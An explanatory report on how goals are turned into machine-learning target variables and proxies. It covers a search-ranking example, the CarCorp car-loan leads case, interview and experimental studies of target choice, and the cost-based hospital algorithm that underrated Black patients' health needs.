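# How a goal becomes a machine-learning objective: target variables, proxies and ranked results

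## From a goal to a ranked list: the steps and the terms

Machine learning is a way of building software that uses past examples to predict something about new cases. Search engines, video sites, social networks and hospitals use it to rank web pages, videos, posts and patients. They start with a goal in ordinary words, such as showing people relevant results or finding the patients who need extra care. A learning algorithm can't use a goal in that form. It needs a table of past cases, with one column to predict, and a formula that measures how wrong the predictions are. People have to choose the column and the formula, and decide how to turn the predictions into a ranking.

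Practitioners call this work problem formulation. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, use hiring as their example. An employer wants to find good employees. The company's records contain sales figures, but no entry for "good" or "personable". So the employer defines a good employee as one who sells a lot, and uses a model to predict each applicant's sales. This change of question may be reasonable, since sales are clearly defined, but it ignores an applicant's skill at training new colleagues unless that skill shows up in the sales figures.

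### The steps

Suppose a small search engine must order three pages, A, B and C, for one query. Its goal is to give searchers a page that answers their question. Google's *Understand the problem*, part of its course material for engineers, recommends stating the goal without mentioning machine learning before considering whether to use it.

The goal refers to a construct, a quality that nobody can observe directly. Here the construct is the searcher's satisfaction with the page. The notation below comes from *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, where Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) write the construct as Y* and call it the "target outcome".

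The search engine does record other things: clicks, seconds spent on a page, perhaps answers to a one-question survey that some visitors see. These are the observed outcomes, U. From them engineers build the target variable, which is the measurable quantity that the model will learn to predict:

Y = g(U)

The function g is a rule that people write. It can copy a single column, so that Y is 1 if the searcher clicked and 0 otherwise. It can also combine columns, so that Y is 1 only if the searcher clicked and then answered "yes, this helped". Either way, Y is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the construct. The value of Y for one past case (one searcher, one page, one visit) is a label.

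Features, written X, are the information the model may use, such as the words of the query and the text of the page. The model is a function f that turns X into a prediction of Y. Training adjusts the numbers inside f to minimize the loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors.

A common loss is the squared difference between label and prediction, averaged over all cases. Suppose 1,000 searchers have seen page B and 300 of them clicked. If f predicts 0.12 for each of them, the average loss is 0.3 × 0.88² + 0.7 × 0.12², or about 0.242. If it predicts 0.30, the loss falls to 0.21, the lowest possible for any single prediction. Training therefore moves the prediction towards the click rate, but only because the labels record clicks. If they recorded survey answers, the same formula would move the prediction towards the average survey answer.

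The loss is a choice as well. Google's *Framing an ML problem* gives the case of a service that keeps a video in fast storage only if it expects at least 30 views. For a video that gets exactly 30, predictions of 28 and 32 have the same loss, although the service would store the video in one case and not in the other. (Search engines often use losses that depend on the order of a whole list.)

The last step produces the score, the number the system uses to sort the items. A score can be a single prediction or a calculation from several. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes the basic strategy as ranking the items in descending order of predicted score.

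### Three pages and three orders

Give the three pages some illustrative figures. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Page | Chance of a click | Chance that a click satisfies | Chance of a satisfied click |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.09 |

B might be a page with an appealing title and thin content. If the engine sorts by the chance of a click, the list is B, C, A. Sorting by the chance of a satisfied click gives C, A, B, and sorting by satisfaction after a click gives A, C, B. Each page comes top once, and model error isn't the cause, because we assume every figure in the table is exactly right.

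Whether A or C should rank first is less obvious than the case against B. Satisfaction after a click covers only the people who clicked, whereas the chance of a satisfied click covers everyone who saw the result. A satisfies eight in ten visitors, but only ten in a hundred searchers click on it. If each result is shown alone to a hundred searchers, A satisfies 8 of them, C satisfies 9 and B satisfies 6. C should rank first if the aim is to satisfy the most searchers, and A should rank first if the aim is to avoid wasted clicks. Both aims are reasonable readings of the stated goal, "give searchers a page that answers their question".

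"Satisfied" in this table also has to refer to something recorded, such as a yes in the survey. A survey answer is a stated preference (what people say when asked), which may differ from what their behaviour suggests. It is usually a better guide to satisfaction than a click, but it is still a Y, not the Y*.

### What data can test

Guo and colleagues use their notation mainly to show that engineers can train and test f but not g. Because Y is in the data, engineers can hold back some labelled cases, have the model predict them, and compare the predictions with the labels. Doing the same for g would require a column of Y* values, and g is needed only because the data has no such column.

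The system can fail because f predicts Y badly or because Y is the wrong target. Suppose that f is poor and puts B's chance of a click at 0.12 instead of 0.30. Sorting by predicted clicks then gives the order C, B, A. Engineers will catch this error, since the held-back cases contain about 300 clicks per thousand views where the model predicted 120. After they fix f, B moves to the top. If searchers look only at the first result, the number satisfied per hundred then drops from 9 to 6. The service has got worse even though the model is more accurate, because clicks are the wrong Y.

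Further testing on clicks would not reveal this, because the test labels come from the same rule as the training labels. Passi and Barocas make the same point about police data, where arrests often stand in for crime. If arrests misrepresent crime in both the training and test cases, "there is simply no way to know when the model is making mistakes".

In practice, a few cases sometimes have a more trusted measurement to check against. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare. One of them worked on an online tutoring platform and wanted to know how well its pupils could read. Only a small fraction of schools supplied reading-test scores, so the data scientist trained a model to estimate reading ability from pupils' behaviour in an early lesson, then checked the estimates against those scores. This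 check provides real evidence about g, but it still compares one proxy with another, and the data scientist acknowledged that the tests were imperfect too. At some point, someone who knows the subject has to judge that a measurement is close enough.

Several of the people Guerdan and colleagues interviewed had hard cut-offs for predictive accuracy. One went ahead with a project only if the model reached an AUROC of 0.7. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The interviewees were flexible about validity, meaning whether Y measures what it should, and tolerated more imperfection when the stakes seemed low. The main reason is probably that accuracy, unlike validity, comes as a single number. In an experiment with 48 students, Guo and colleagues found a similar tendency to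 favour targets that are easy to predict.

### What people settle when they write g

Writing g means answering several questions that the goal leaves open, including which people to cover. A data scientist in the interviews built a model to flag patients in a general clinic who might have coeliac disease. The model accurately predicted the test results used as labels. But only patients who had already looked ill to a doctor had test results, and the clinic meant to run the model on everyone who came in. The team could not solve this problem and dropped the project. The search engine has the same problem if it learns about satisfaction only from people who clicked. People also click more on results near the top, regardless of quality (position bias), so the labels partly reflect the engine's earlier ranking.

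A target variable also needs a time period. In *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*, Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues (2021) studied the prediction of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They list six versions of the question "Will this patient develop sepsis?", including within the next 12 hours, in exactly 12 hours, in 8 to 12 hours, and at any time during the stay. They applied four framings to the same hospital data and trained five kinds of model under each. The best AUROC, 0.906, came from a framing in which each sepsis patient's data stop at a fixed time before onset. The best models under the other three framings reached between 0.75 and 0.78.

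Yet Lauritsen and colleagues judged the highest-scoring model to have little or no clinical value because of its framing. Its cases are aligned by the hour of sepsis onset, which ward staff can't know in advance, so they wouldn't know when to run it. The framing also made the task artificially easy, with one sepsis case for every 15 others, compared with one in 750 when the model made predictions at regular intervals through the stay. Anyone comparing the four AUROC figures without reading the definitions of Y would have picked the least useful model.

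A target closer to the construct is not always better, though. Doctors would like a sepsis warning 12 hours ahead, but there are few signs that early. Guo and colleagues point out that a model predicting sepsis three or six hours ahead may do more good, because its warnings are reliable enough to act on.

The choice of outcome is the most visible of these decisions. Google works through it for a video service whose goal is to recommend useful videos. No column says "useful to this user", so the engineers need a stand-in, and each candidate has a fault:

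- Most users never press "like".
- Some people never share videos, and others share a video because they dislike it.
- Predicting who will press play favours clickbait.
- Viewing time favours long videos over short ones.

Google advises choosing the proxy with the fewest problems for the intended use. That is sensible, but it leaves open how to count those problems.

A data scientist may also choose a target variable because the available data can predict it. One data scientist interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues wanted to predict complications of diabetes and began with heart disease. Heart disease was hard to predict, so the data scientist switched to kidney function, which was strongly related to blood markers already in the data. These markers were so close to the definition of the new outcome that it was doubtful whether the model had found anything. The data scientist accepted this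 because the project only had to demonstrate a method, but would have been stricter about a model for use in a clinic.

The same outcome can be predicted in different forms. A company that worries about customers leaving can predict how much each one will use the service next month, or only whether usage will fall below some threshold. *Target Variable Engineering* (Clark, 2023) compared the two forms on data from Airbnb, Kickstarter and Yelp. The numeric targets needed on average 87 rounds of tuning to come within 5% of the best result, while the yes-or-no versions needed about 6. The smaller amount of tuning is a reason to use a threshold, but a threshold treats a customer just below it like one who has left altogether.

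Often no single target is clearly best. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) reports that models trained on different targets can be about equally useful for deciding who gets a scarce resource. An organisation can then choose among those targets to treat groups more fairly without giving up much else.

### Several predictions in one score

The search engine does not have to choose between clicks and satisfied clicks. It can predict both and add them up:

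score = P(click) + w × P(satisfied click)

The weight w is how much a satisfied click adds to the score on top of a plain click. With the figures above, the scores are 0.10 + 0.08w for A, 0.30 + 0.06w for B and 0.15 + 0.09w for C. At w = 0, only clicks count, and the order is B, C, A. C passes B when 0.03w exceeds 0.15, so the order becomes C, B, A once w is greater than 5. A passes B when 0.02w exceeds 0.20, so the order becomes C, A, B once w is greater than 10.

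The model, the data and the predictions are the same at w = 4 and at w = 11. A person has changed only one number in the formula. Because C is ahead of A on both predictions, no positive weight can put A above C. To get the order A, C, B, someone would have to put a different prediction into the sum.

Large services use the same construction with more terms. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, write it as wᵀy, where y is a list of predicted user actions and w is a list of their weights. They cite leaked TikTok documents in which the score is a weighted sum of the predicted chances of a like, a comment and a play, and the expected playing time. Clicks, likes, replies, viewing time and similar actions are called engagement.

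Users can also set the weights. In a scheme from *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), a language model rates how strongly a post expresses certain values, and each user gives every value a weight between −1 and 1. A post rated 6 for "caring" scores 6 for a user with weight 1 and goes to the top of the feed, while for a user with weight −1 it scores −6 and goes to the bottom.

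Milli and colleagues report that in most companies employees set the weights, guided by user surveys, their own judgement and A/B tests. An A/B test is a live experiment in which random groups of users get different versions of a system. The company decides which version to keep using a measure called a launch metric, which must also stand in for the goal, so the original problem returns. In the video example from Google, the goal is useful videos, and success means that users spend 20% more time on the site. Time on the site is another proxy for usefulness, with much the same fault as viewing time.

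Milli and colleagues analyse how to set the weights in a simple model with one user and two competing items, one of which the user would value more on reflection. They call an action value-faithful to the extent that the user is more likely to take it on the better item than on the worse one. If producers do not try to game the system, the best weight for an action is proportional to its value-faithfulness divided by the variance of its prediction. Suppose that a yes in the survey is twice as value-faithful as a click, but that answers are rare and the prediction therefore has four times the variance. The survey should then get half the weight of the click. This is a good reason to rely on clicks, which are plentiful, even when everyone agrees that they are the cruder sign. To apply the formula, however, engineers must already have a judgement about Y*, because they can't work out how value-faithful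 an action is without knowing which items users really value.

### CRISP-DM and the conversion step

Concern about this translation predates most of the systems that now depend on it. In late 1996 three companies, Daimler-Benz, NCR and the software firm that became part of SPSS, began work on a standard procedure for data mining, as the commercial use of such methods was then called. Their consortium, with money from the European Commission, published the procedure in August 2000 as the Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining. *CRISP-DM 1.0* (Chapman, Clinton and colleagues, 2000) divides a project into six phases: business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment.

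Turning a goal into a target is part of business understanding. They warn that neglecting this step can mean spending much effort on "the right answers to the wrong questions". They distinguish a business goal, such as increasing catalogue sales to existing customers, from a data mining goal, such as predicting how many widgets a customer will buy given past purchases, age, salary and the price. Meeting the data mining goal may not serve the business goal. A customer who is going to buy ten widgets anyway gets a high prediction, but sending that customer a catalogue would not increase sales.

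The guide provides for both kinds of failure. Analysts test the model on data kept apart from the training data to check f, and in the evaluation phase they ask whether the model meets the business objectives, which should reveal a bad g. But Passi and Barocas call the conversion of the business goal into a data mining goal "underspecified in the extreme".

Later methods still give little guidance on which machine-learning task to choose. Trabelsi, Benzarti and colleagues (2026), in *From Business Problems to AI Solutions*, reviewed 18 approaches to turning business problems into machine-learning tasks, including CRISP-DM. Four gave partial guidance on this choice and none gave strong guidance. In their example, the goal of losing fewer customers could become a prediction of who will leave, a prediction of when, a search for groups of similar customers, or a recommendation of what to offer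 each one. These tasks need different data, and only some companies have the data for all four. The data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed mostly worked in the opposite direction from the CRISP-DM diagram, starting with the columns they had and adjusting the question until they could answer it with those columns.

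## Car-loan leads: how the available data decided what was predicted

Passi and Barocas studied a company that adjusted its question in this way several times, while its stated goal stayed recognisably the same. One of them worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce group. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collected the details of people who wanted to buy a car on credit but had a short credit history or a low credit score (about 300 to 600). Car dealers bought these details, known in the trade as leads, because few dealers had the money or skill to collect their own.

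CarCorp's project manager wanted to "improve the quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. The company handled close to two million leads in 2017, but its data had no column for quality.

### From quality to a score of 500

People at CarCorp disagreed about what made a lead good. Some looked at the person's salary, others at whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They all accepted that a good lead brought the dealer business, so they settled on financeability, or how likely the person was to get a loan through a given dealer. Dealers had different approval rules, so a lead that one could finance might be useless to another. The task became predicting which dealer was most likely to finance each lead.

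The labels for this task would be dealers' past decisions. CarCorp had too few of these because most dealers did not report which leads they had approved and had little reason to do so. The data scientists advised the business team to invest in collecting these decisions. In the meantime, both teams looked for something to predict from the data they already had.

They turned to credit scores, which strongly influence dealers' decisions. CarCorp could not get exact scores, since American law requires the person's consent and people have no reason to give it to a company that doesn't lend. But partner firms supplied approximate ranges, such as 476–525, for about 10% of the leads. Adding these ranges to the features improved CarCorp's predictions of financeability for those leads. The business team asked whether machine learning could estimate the range for the other 90%, although the analysts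 had struggled to do this with ordinary statistics.

Ron (a pseudonym), one of the analysts, said that two people could have the same age, income and housing payment but "wildly different credit scores". A dealer could finance one and not the other. This made the score ranges valuable, but it also exposed a weakness in the plan, because a model can't tell the two people apart using the other columns. A score predicted from those columns adds no new information about a person. It could help only because CarCorp had more score ranges than dealer decisions to learn from.

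The partners also divided the scale at different points. One might use 476–525 and 526–575, another 451–500 and 501–550. Overlapping ranges can't serve as the classes a model predicts. Market research and, to some extent, word of mouth suggested to the analysts that a score above 500 made approval much more likely. With a single threshold at 500, the data scientist, Alex, no longer had to reconcile ranges such as 376–425 and 401–450, since both lie below it. The target variable became binary, recording whether a person's score was above 500.

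### Why the classifier failed

The threshold solved the problem of overlapping ranges except where a range crossed the threshold. Many leads had the range 476–525, which covers 25 scores above 500 and 25 at or below it. These leads could belong to either class, and nothing in the record showed which. Alex tried several ways of separating them, and the best did slightly better than chance.

Leaving these leads out of the training data would give clean labels, but the model would then learn nothing from people close to 500. CarCorp most needed predictions for these people, because a dealer in this market wants to find those just above 500.

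Alex also thought the data had too few features. The team tried free figures from the tax authorities on incomes and house affordability by postal area, but these did not help. They considered buying data from Experian, a credit bureau. Alex could not tell whether it would improve the model without trying it, and the company did not want to pay for data that might be useless. Two months later CarCorp halted the project.

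### A chain of proxies

Passi and Barocas call the result a chain of proxies. A score above 500 stood in for a dealer's decision, the decision stood in for financeability, and financeability stood in for quality. There was a sensible reason for each step, but errors can build up along the chain. It is longer than the single substitution in, for example, a health programme that predicts patients' costs instead of their needs.

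Suppose each of the three stand-ins agrees with the thing it replaces for 90% of leads, and that the errors are unrelated and equally likely in both directions. The threshold then agrees with quality for (1 + 0.8³)/2, or about 76%, of leads, where 0.8 is 0.9 minus 0.1. If a model predicts the right side of the threshold 55% of the time, its predictions match quality about 53% of the time. Related errors can reduce the agreement further. Even if each of two successive stand-ins has a correlation of 0.7 with the thing it replaces, the second may have no correlation with the original.

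The chain also changed how people at CarCorp explained the failure. Ron called the failure a "selection-bias problem", since everyone in the data had come to CarCorp because they found it hard to get credit. He thought a model could tell a person with a credit score of 750 from one with 450, but could not distinguish between people with low scores. People have bad credit for thousands of reasons, such as gambling, divorce or an unstable income in the past, and CarCorp could not record most of them.

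This account convincingly explains why a model could not tell whether a person's score was above or below 500. But nobody had shown that CarCorp could not meet its original goal of sending dealers leads they could use. The teams had found only that they lacked records of dealers' decisions, which dealers might have supplied with the right incentive. Ron probably described the failure as he did because, by the end, the teams used "good lead" to mean "score above 500" in their everyday work and measured progress only by the classifier's accuracy.

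### Whose interests each version served

All the versions served CarCorp's aim of keeping dealers as customers, but they would have affected dealers and borrowers differently. The matching version would have followed each dealer's past decisions and given most borrowers some chance, since it would have matched them with the dealer most likely to say yes. The threshold version would have sent dealers only people with scores above 500. A person with a score of 480 might never have reached a dealer, even if some dealers had lent to such people before.

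Matching therefore looks better for borrowers, but Passi and Barocas point out that it would repeat any bias in dealers' past approvals. The threshold might lead dealers to consider people unlike those they had financed before. Passi and Barocas leave open which concern is more serious. The case for the threshold seems weaker, because the threshold would shut out everyone below 500 and could help only those above it whom dealers had been overlooking.

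The available data, the cost of more data and the type of task decided the matter, which the teams did not explicitly debate. Passi and Barocas report no definition that measured whether the loan was good for the borrower.

In other projects, the objection is to the target itself. Some American universities predict how large a discount will persuade each applicant to enrol. In an example that Passi and Barocas quote, a university takes a $20,000 scholarship that would cover one poor student's full tuition and splits it among four wealthier applicants. Each pays the remaining $15,000 a year, which brings in $240,000 over four years. Even if the model predicts enrolment well, using it this way moves aid from poorer students to richer ones.

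### How the choice of target can produce unequal results

Barocas and Selbst (2016) examined such effects under American employment law in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*. Passi and Barocas draw on that article to describe three ways the choice of target can disadvantage a group, even if nobody intends it.

If the quality an employer selects for is less common in one group than in another, even a perfect model will reject a larger share of that group. The employer may have a good defence if the job requires the quality, but the defence is much weaker if another target would serve the business as well with less disparity.

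The records may also measure the target less accurately for some groups, as arrest records do for crime. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), given to the federal agency that enforces the employment law, describes an employer who rates disabled workers below colleagues who perform no better. Training a model on those ratings treats them as accurate. At CarCorp, dealers' past approvals could also have been a less accurate measure for some groups.

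Finally, the target may be harder to predict for one group, so the model makes more mistakes about its members. The testimony gives the example of a firm with only a few successful older employees, whose backgrounds differ from those of its many successful younger ones. The model will mostly learn to recognize success among younger employees.

Engineers can find the first and third of these problems by comparing selection rates and error rates between groups. Biased labels are harder to detect because the test data contain the same bias.

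### How typical the case is

CarCorp was a single project, which Passi and Barocas chose because the work of formulating the problem was especially visible there. They saw similar dynamics in several other projects at the same group. Guerdan and colleagues covered more organisations in less depth, interviewing eight data scientists in education and seven in healthcare. Each described past projects and worked through an invented one.

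The interviewees weighed five criteria when they chose a target: validity, predictive performance, simplicity, portability and the resources required. Simplicity mattered because other people had to accept the result. One data scientist built a measure of pupils' "engagement" from several outcomes, but engineers and product managers distrusted it when it contradicted their beliefs about new features. Portability is how easily a definition can be used elsewhere. A data scientist in veterinary medicine used coarse health information so that the model could run in different clinics. Resources mattered to the data scientist at the tutoring platform, who did not want to collect more reading-test scores because each test takes time from pupils' lessons.

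When a target fell short, the interviewees used five strategies to change it:

- Piggybacking means borrowing a formulation from earlier work. A team building a tool to grade essays from one to six adopted the field's most prominent accuracy measure, and got a model that almost never gave a six. Some students rewrote an essay 30 to 60 times in pursuit of a perfect score. The team then chose a measure that left some chance of one.
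- Composing means combining several outcomes. To measure students' "academic work ethic", a data scientist predicted their grades from standardised test scores. Students whose actual grades fell below the prediction counted as having a weak work ethic.
- Swapping means replacing the outcome, as in the diabetes project that moved from heart disease to kidney function.
- Bridging means using a cheap, plentiful measure and checking it against a scarce, trusted one, as the tutoring platform did with its early lesson and the reading tests.
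- Refining means adjusting a definition in small steps. A data scientist and a vet worked out which records should count as a given animal disease, such as diabetes in dogs. They read clinical notes, found the animals that the current rule misclassified, and changed the rule, 20 to 30 times over. The data scientist was content with a rule that mislabelled about 10% of cases.

Guerdan and colleagues classify the CarCorp project as swapping. That fits the change from predicting dealers' decisions to predicting credit scores, but the cutoff at 500 looks more like refining. Their interviews suggest that CarCorp's way of working is common, though they recruited participants through their own professional networks and from only two sectors.

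Some firms construct their targets more deliberately. *Learning to Match* (Mavridis, Estevez and Bernardi, 2018) describes how the travel site Booking.com models whether a visitor is flexible about dates. The target could be the number of different dates the visitor looks at, whether the visitor books dates other than those on the screen, or the answer to a direct question. The company considers how easily a model can learn each target, but also how close the data are to the concept, how many users the resulting feature would affect, and whether the cases with labels differ from the rest. If several targets look good, it tries them all in A/B tests. If no existing data will do, it can ask its users a question.

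Mavridis and colleagues also give a test for unrepresentative labels, in which engineers train a simple model to distinguish labelled cases from unlabelled ones. If the model succeeds easily, the bias is severe. The test would have been useful at CarCorp, because only some of its sources supplied credit-score ranges. A model that worked on the 10% of leads with a range might still have failed on the other 90%.

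### An experiment with 55 possible targets

Guo and colleagues tested whether seeing performance figures changes the target that people choose, which interviews can't establish. Their participants were 48 science and engineering students, all of whom had taken at least a course or tutorial in machine learning. The students imagined working for a university during the Covid pandemic. In one task they chose a target for a model that would find students with mental-health problems, and in the other they chose a target for a model that would find students whose academic performance had dropped.

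Each task offered ten yes-or-no outcomes from a student survey. For mental health, they ranged from "Frequently feel worried about mental health" to "Frequently online grocery shopping". A target could be one outcome or two joined by "or", so there were 55 candidates (10 single outcomes and 45 pairs). For any candidate, participants could see the sensitivity of a model trained on it, which is the share of positive cases the model found. The instructions asked them to consider both sensitivity and the target's relevance to the goal, but didn't say how much weight to give each.

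The researchers built four interfaces, and each participant used two of them, one per task. The basic version let participants build and test targets without recommendations. The second ranked all 55 candidates by sensitivity. The third ranked them by relevance, which a language model estimated by comparing the wording of the target with the wording of the goal. The fourth put first the candidates that no other candidate beat on both measures.

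People who worked unaided or saw the sensitivity ranking chose targets that were easier to predict and less relevant than those chosen with the other two interfaces. The differences in relevance were large, between 1.1 and 1.3 standard deviations. Unaided participants typically began with relevant targets and moved towards more predictable ones as they saw results. They do not seem to have noticed the loss of relevance, since participants rated their final choice "moderately relevant" on average whichever interface they used. One participant, using the sensitivity ranking, switched to targets with higher figures and then thought of reasons why they might be relevant.

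The participants were students, and Guo and colleagues accept that experts might pay less attention to sensitivity. The researchers also deliberately built in the conflict between relevance and sensitivity. For mental health, they picked survey outcomes that showed it. For academic performance, they reused the same data under new names and gave the most relevant name to the outcome hardest to predict. We can therefore learn from the experiment what people do when the two aims conflict, but not how often they conflict in practice.

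The relevance score is also a proxy, and two of the interfaces showed participants the same score that the researchers later used to judge their choices. The score did agree with human judgements about as well as people agreed with one another. The researchers also recalculated relevance from participants' own comparisons of targets. By this measure, people who saw the sensitivity ranking still chose less relevant targets than people with either interface that displayed relevance, but the gap between unaided participants and those with the combined ranking became borderline (p = 0.066). The evidence that a performance ranking leads people away from the goal is therefore stronger than the evidence that people stray from it unaided.

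CarCorp abandoned its preferred target before training a model on it, because the labels were missing. The students, by contrast, had data for every candidate target and moved towards the ones that a model could predict.

### The case for improvising

Guerdan and colleagues describe data scientists' work as *bricolage*, Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making do with whatever is at hand, and argue that it can produce good targets that nobody would have planned. They do not conclude that data scientists should fix a definition first and then collect data to fit it. The data scientist at the tutoring platform said that, with unlimited access to data, the team would have collected test results for everyone. Because they lacked that data, they used the early lesson instead, and found that their rewritten material helped poor readers a great deal.

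The work-ethic measure came from someone who had taught first-year students. Students with low scores were more willing to copy homework, and the scores also matched later records of who stayed on and graduated. Some researchers have proposed requiring teams to settle the target before training any model. That requirement could have prevented such discoveries.

In both of these successful examples, the data scientist had something outside the model to check against, reading tests in one case and graduation records in the other. CarCorp had a partial check, since the score ranges had improved its predictions of financeability, but it relied on market research and hearsay for the cut at 500. The success stories also come from the people who did the work, many of them highly experienced, and Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that novices may improvise less well.

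They also found several projects in which people had lowered their standard of validity to gain accuracy or simplicity. They recommend agreeing on a minimum for each criterion before starting, and stopping if no target can meet all of them with the available data. CarCorp could have required any new target to agree reasonably well with the few dealer decisions it had. Testing the 500 threshold against those decisions would have taken little work, and a poor result would have given the company a reason to start paying dealers for their records before Alex trained any classifiers.

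## A hospital programme: predicting cost in place of need

Unlike CarCorp, which lacked labels for the target it wanted, many American health systems had complete records of their target variable and software that predicted it well. The software still passed over many of the patients who most needed help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product without naming it. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) identifies it as ImpactPro, sold by Optum.

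Health systems use such software to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes. These give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra appointments with a primary care doctor and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so the goal is to find the patients who will benefit most. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

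The features come from one year of a patient's insurance claims: age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. They do not include race. The target variable is the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital in the study ranked its patients by predicted spending. It automatically identified those above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For those above the 55th, it sent information to their doctors and asked them to consider the programme.

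The data covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Of these patients, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White, and together they were observed over about 100,000 patient-years (a patient-year is one patient for one calendar year). Unusually for outside researchers, Obermeyer and colleagues had the software's features, scores and labels. They could also link each score to the patient's diagnoses and laboratory results.

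### Equal scores, unequal illness

If the score measures need, Black and White patients with the same score should be equally ill on average. Writing R for the score and H for a measure of health, the condition is

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

where E means the average. The researchers checked this for health and then made the same check with cost in place of H.

The software predicted cost well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who audited the software on how well it predicted cost would have found little wrong.

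Black patients were less healthy than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, according to laboratory results and blood pressure readings. These measurements strengthen the finding because a count of conditions depends partly on whether a doctor has diagnosed each one.

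To show the size of the gap, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the enrolment threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The second figure comes from a simulation that used patients' actual illnesses, which no model would have in advance, and never added sicker White patients from below the threshold. It is therefore not a forecast of what a better model would achieve. When the researchers trained a model to predict illness, the Black share of its top group was 26.7%.

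### Why equal illness cost less

Cost seems a sensible proxy for need because sicker people generally cost more. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year than White patients. The difference was still $1,144 among patients with the same specific conditions. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

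Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,500 of care for a White patient and $2,000 for a Black patient. A White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five will both cost $10,000. A model that predicts cost perfectly would give them the same score, so making cost predictions more accurate can't separate them.

Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of cover does not explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to earlier research on other obstacles, such as transport, child care and time off work. Patients' trust in doctors and the way doctors treat them may also matter. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors, those with Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care. The hospital's data do not show how much each cause contributes.

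### Three labels compared

The researchers then trained three models in the same way, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up in the year. They trained the models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

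| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model performs best on the outcome it was trained to predict, but by no more than 4.4 percentage points over the worst. The Black share nearly doubles between the first row and the last. A buyer who compared only predictive performance would find the models fairly similar, and would probably prefer the first if the test were how well they predicted cost. The Society of Actuaries used that test when it evaluated ten widely used algorithms.

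Doctors' involvement did little to correct the ranking. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.83). Filling the same number of places with the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions would have given 29.2%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers to change the label from future cost to an index that combined predictions of health and cost, keeping the same patients, features and training process. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Some improvement on a health measure was expected because the index includes health,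 but the size of the drop shows that most of the gap came from the label.

Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, located the errors more precisely. They used artificial records that Obermeyer and colleagues had generated from the originals and released to the public, so their figures don't describe real patients. They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The average prediction was 1.35, close to the actual average of 1.36. But the predictions were 0.78 conditions too low for patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, who made up about a third of the data, and too high for healthier groups.

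Black patients were more likely than White patients to be in the group that the score underestimated (49% of Black patient-years, against 33% of White), and within that group it underestimated their number of conditions by 0.61 more than White patients'. A model trained on the number of conditions had no detectable error in any of the groups, though a small overall gap between Black and White patients remained. Modenesi and colleagues also trained a simple cost model, which overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, a difference that an audit of race alone would have missed.

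### Testing cost as a measure of need

Social scientists have long had to measure things they can't observe, and they have tests for whether a measurement is good. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, adapt these tests for computer systems. They consider reliability, which is whether a measurement is repeatable, and construct validity, which they divide into seven aspects and treat as a matter of degree. They apply content, discriminant, predictive and consequential validity to the cost label themselves. The other rows below are this report's application of their definitions to the label, using the hospital's figures where possible.

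| Test | Question | Cost as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability | Do repeated measurements agree if the construct has not changed? | Doubtful: one operation can make a year expensive without any lasting change in health. |
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Yes: sicker patients usually cost more. |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the construct, and only the construct? | No: cost depends on access to care as well as health. |
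| Convergent validity | Does it agree with trusted measures of the same construct? | Partly: high-cost patients have many chronic conditions, but a health model finds more of them. |
| Discriminant validity | Does it also pick up something else? | Yes, which counts against it: at equal illness, cost still differs by race. |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that are not part of the measure? | Unequally: at the same predicted cost, Black patients are sicker. |
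| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers already believe about the construct? | Weakly: Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions on average but cost only 12% more. |
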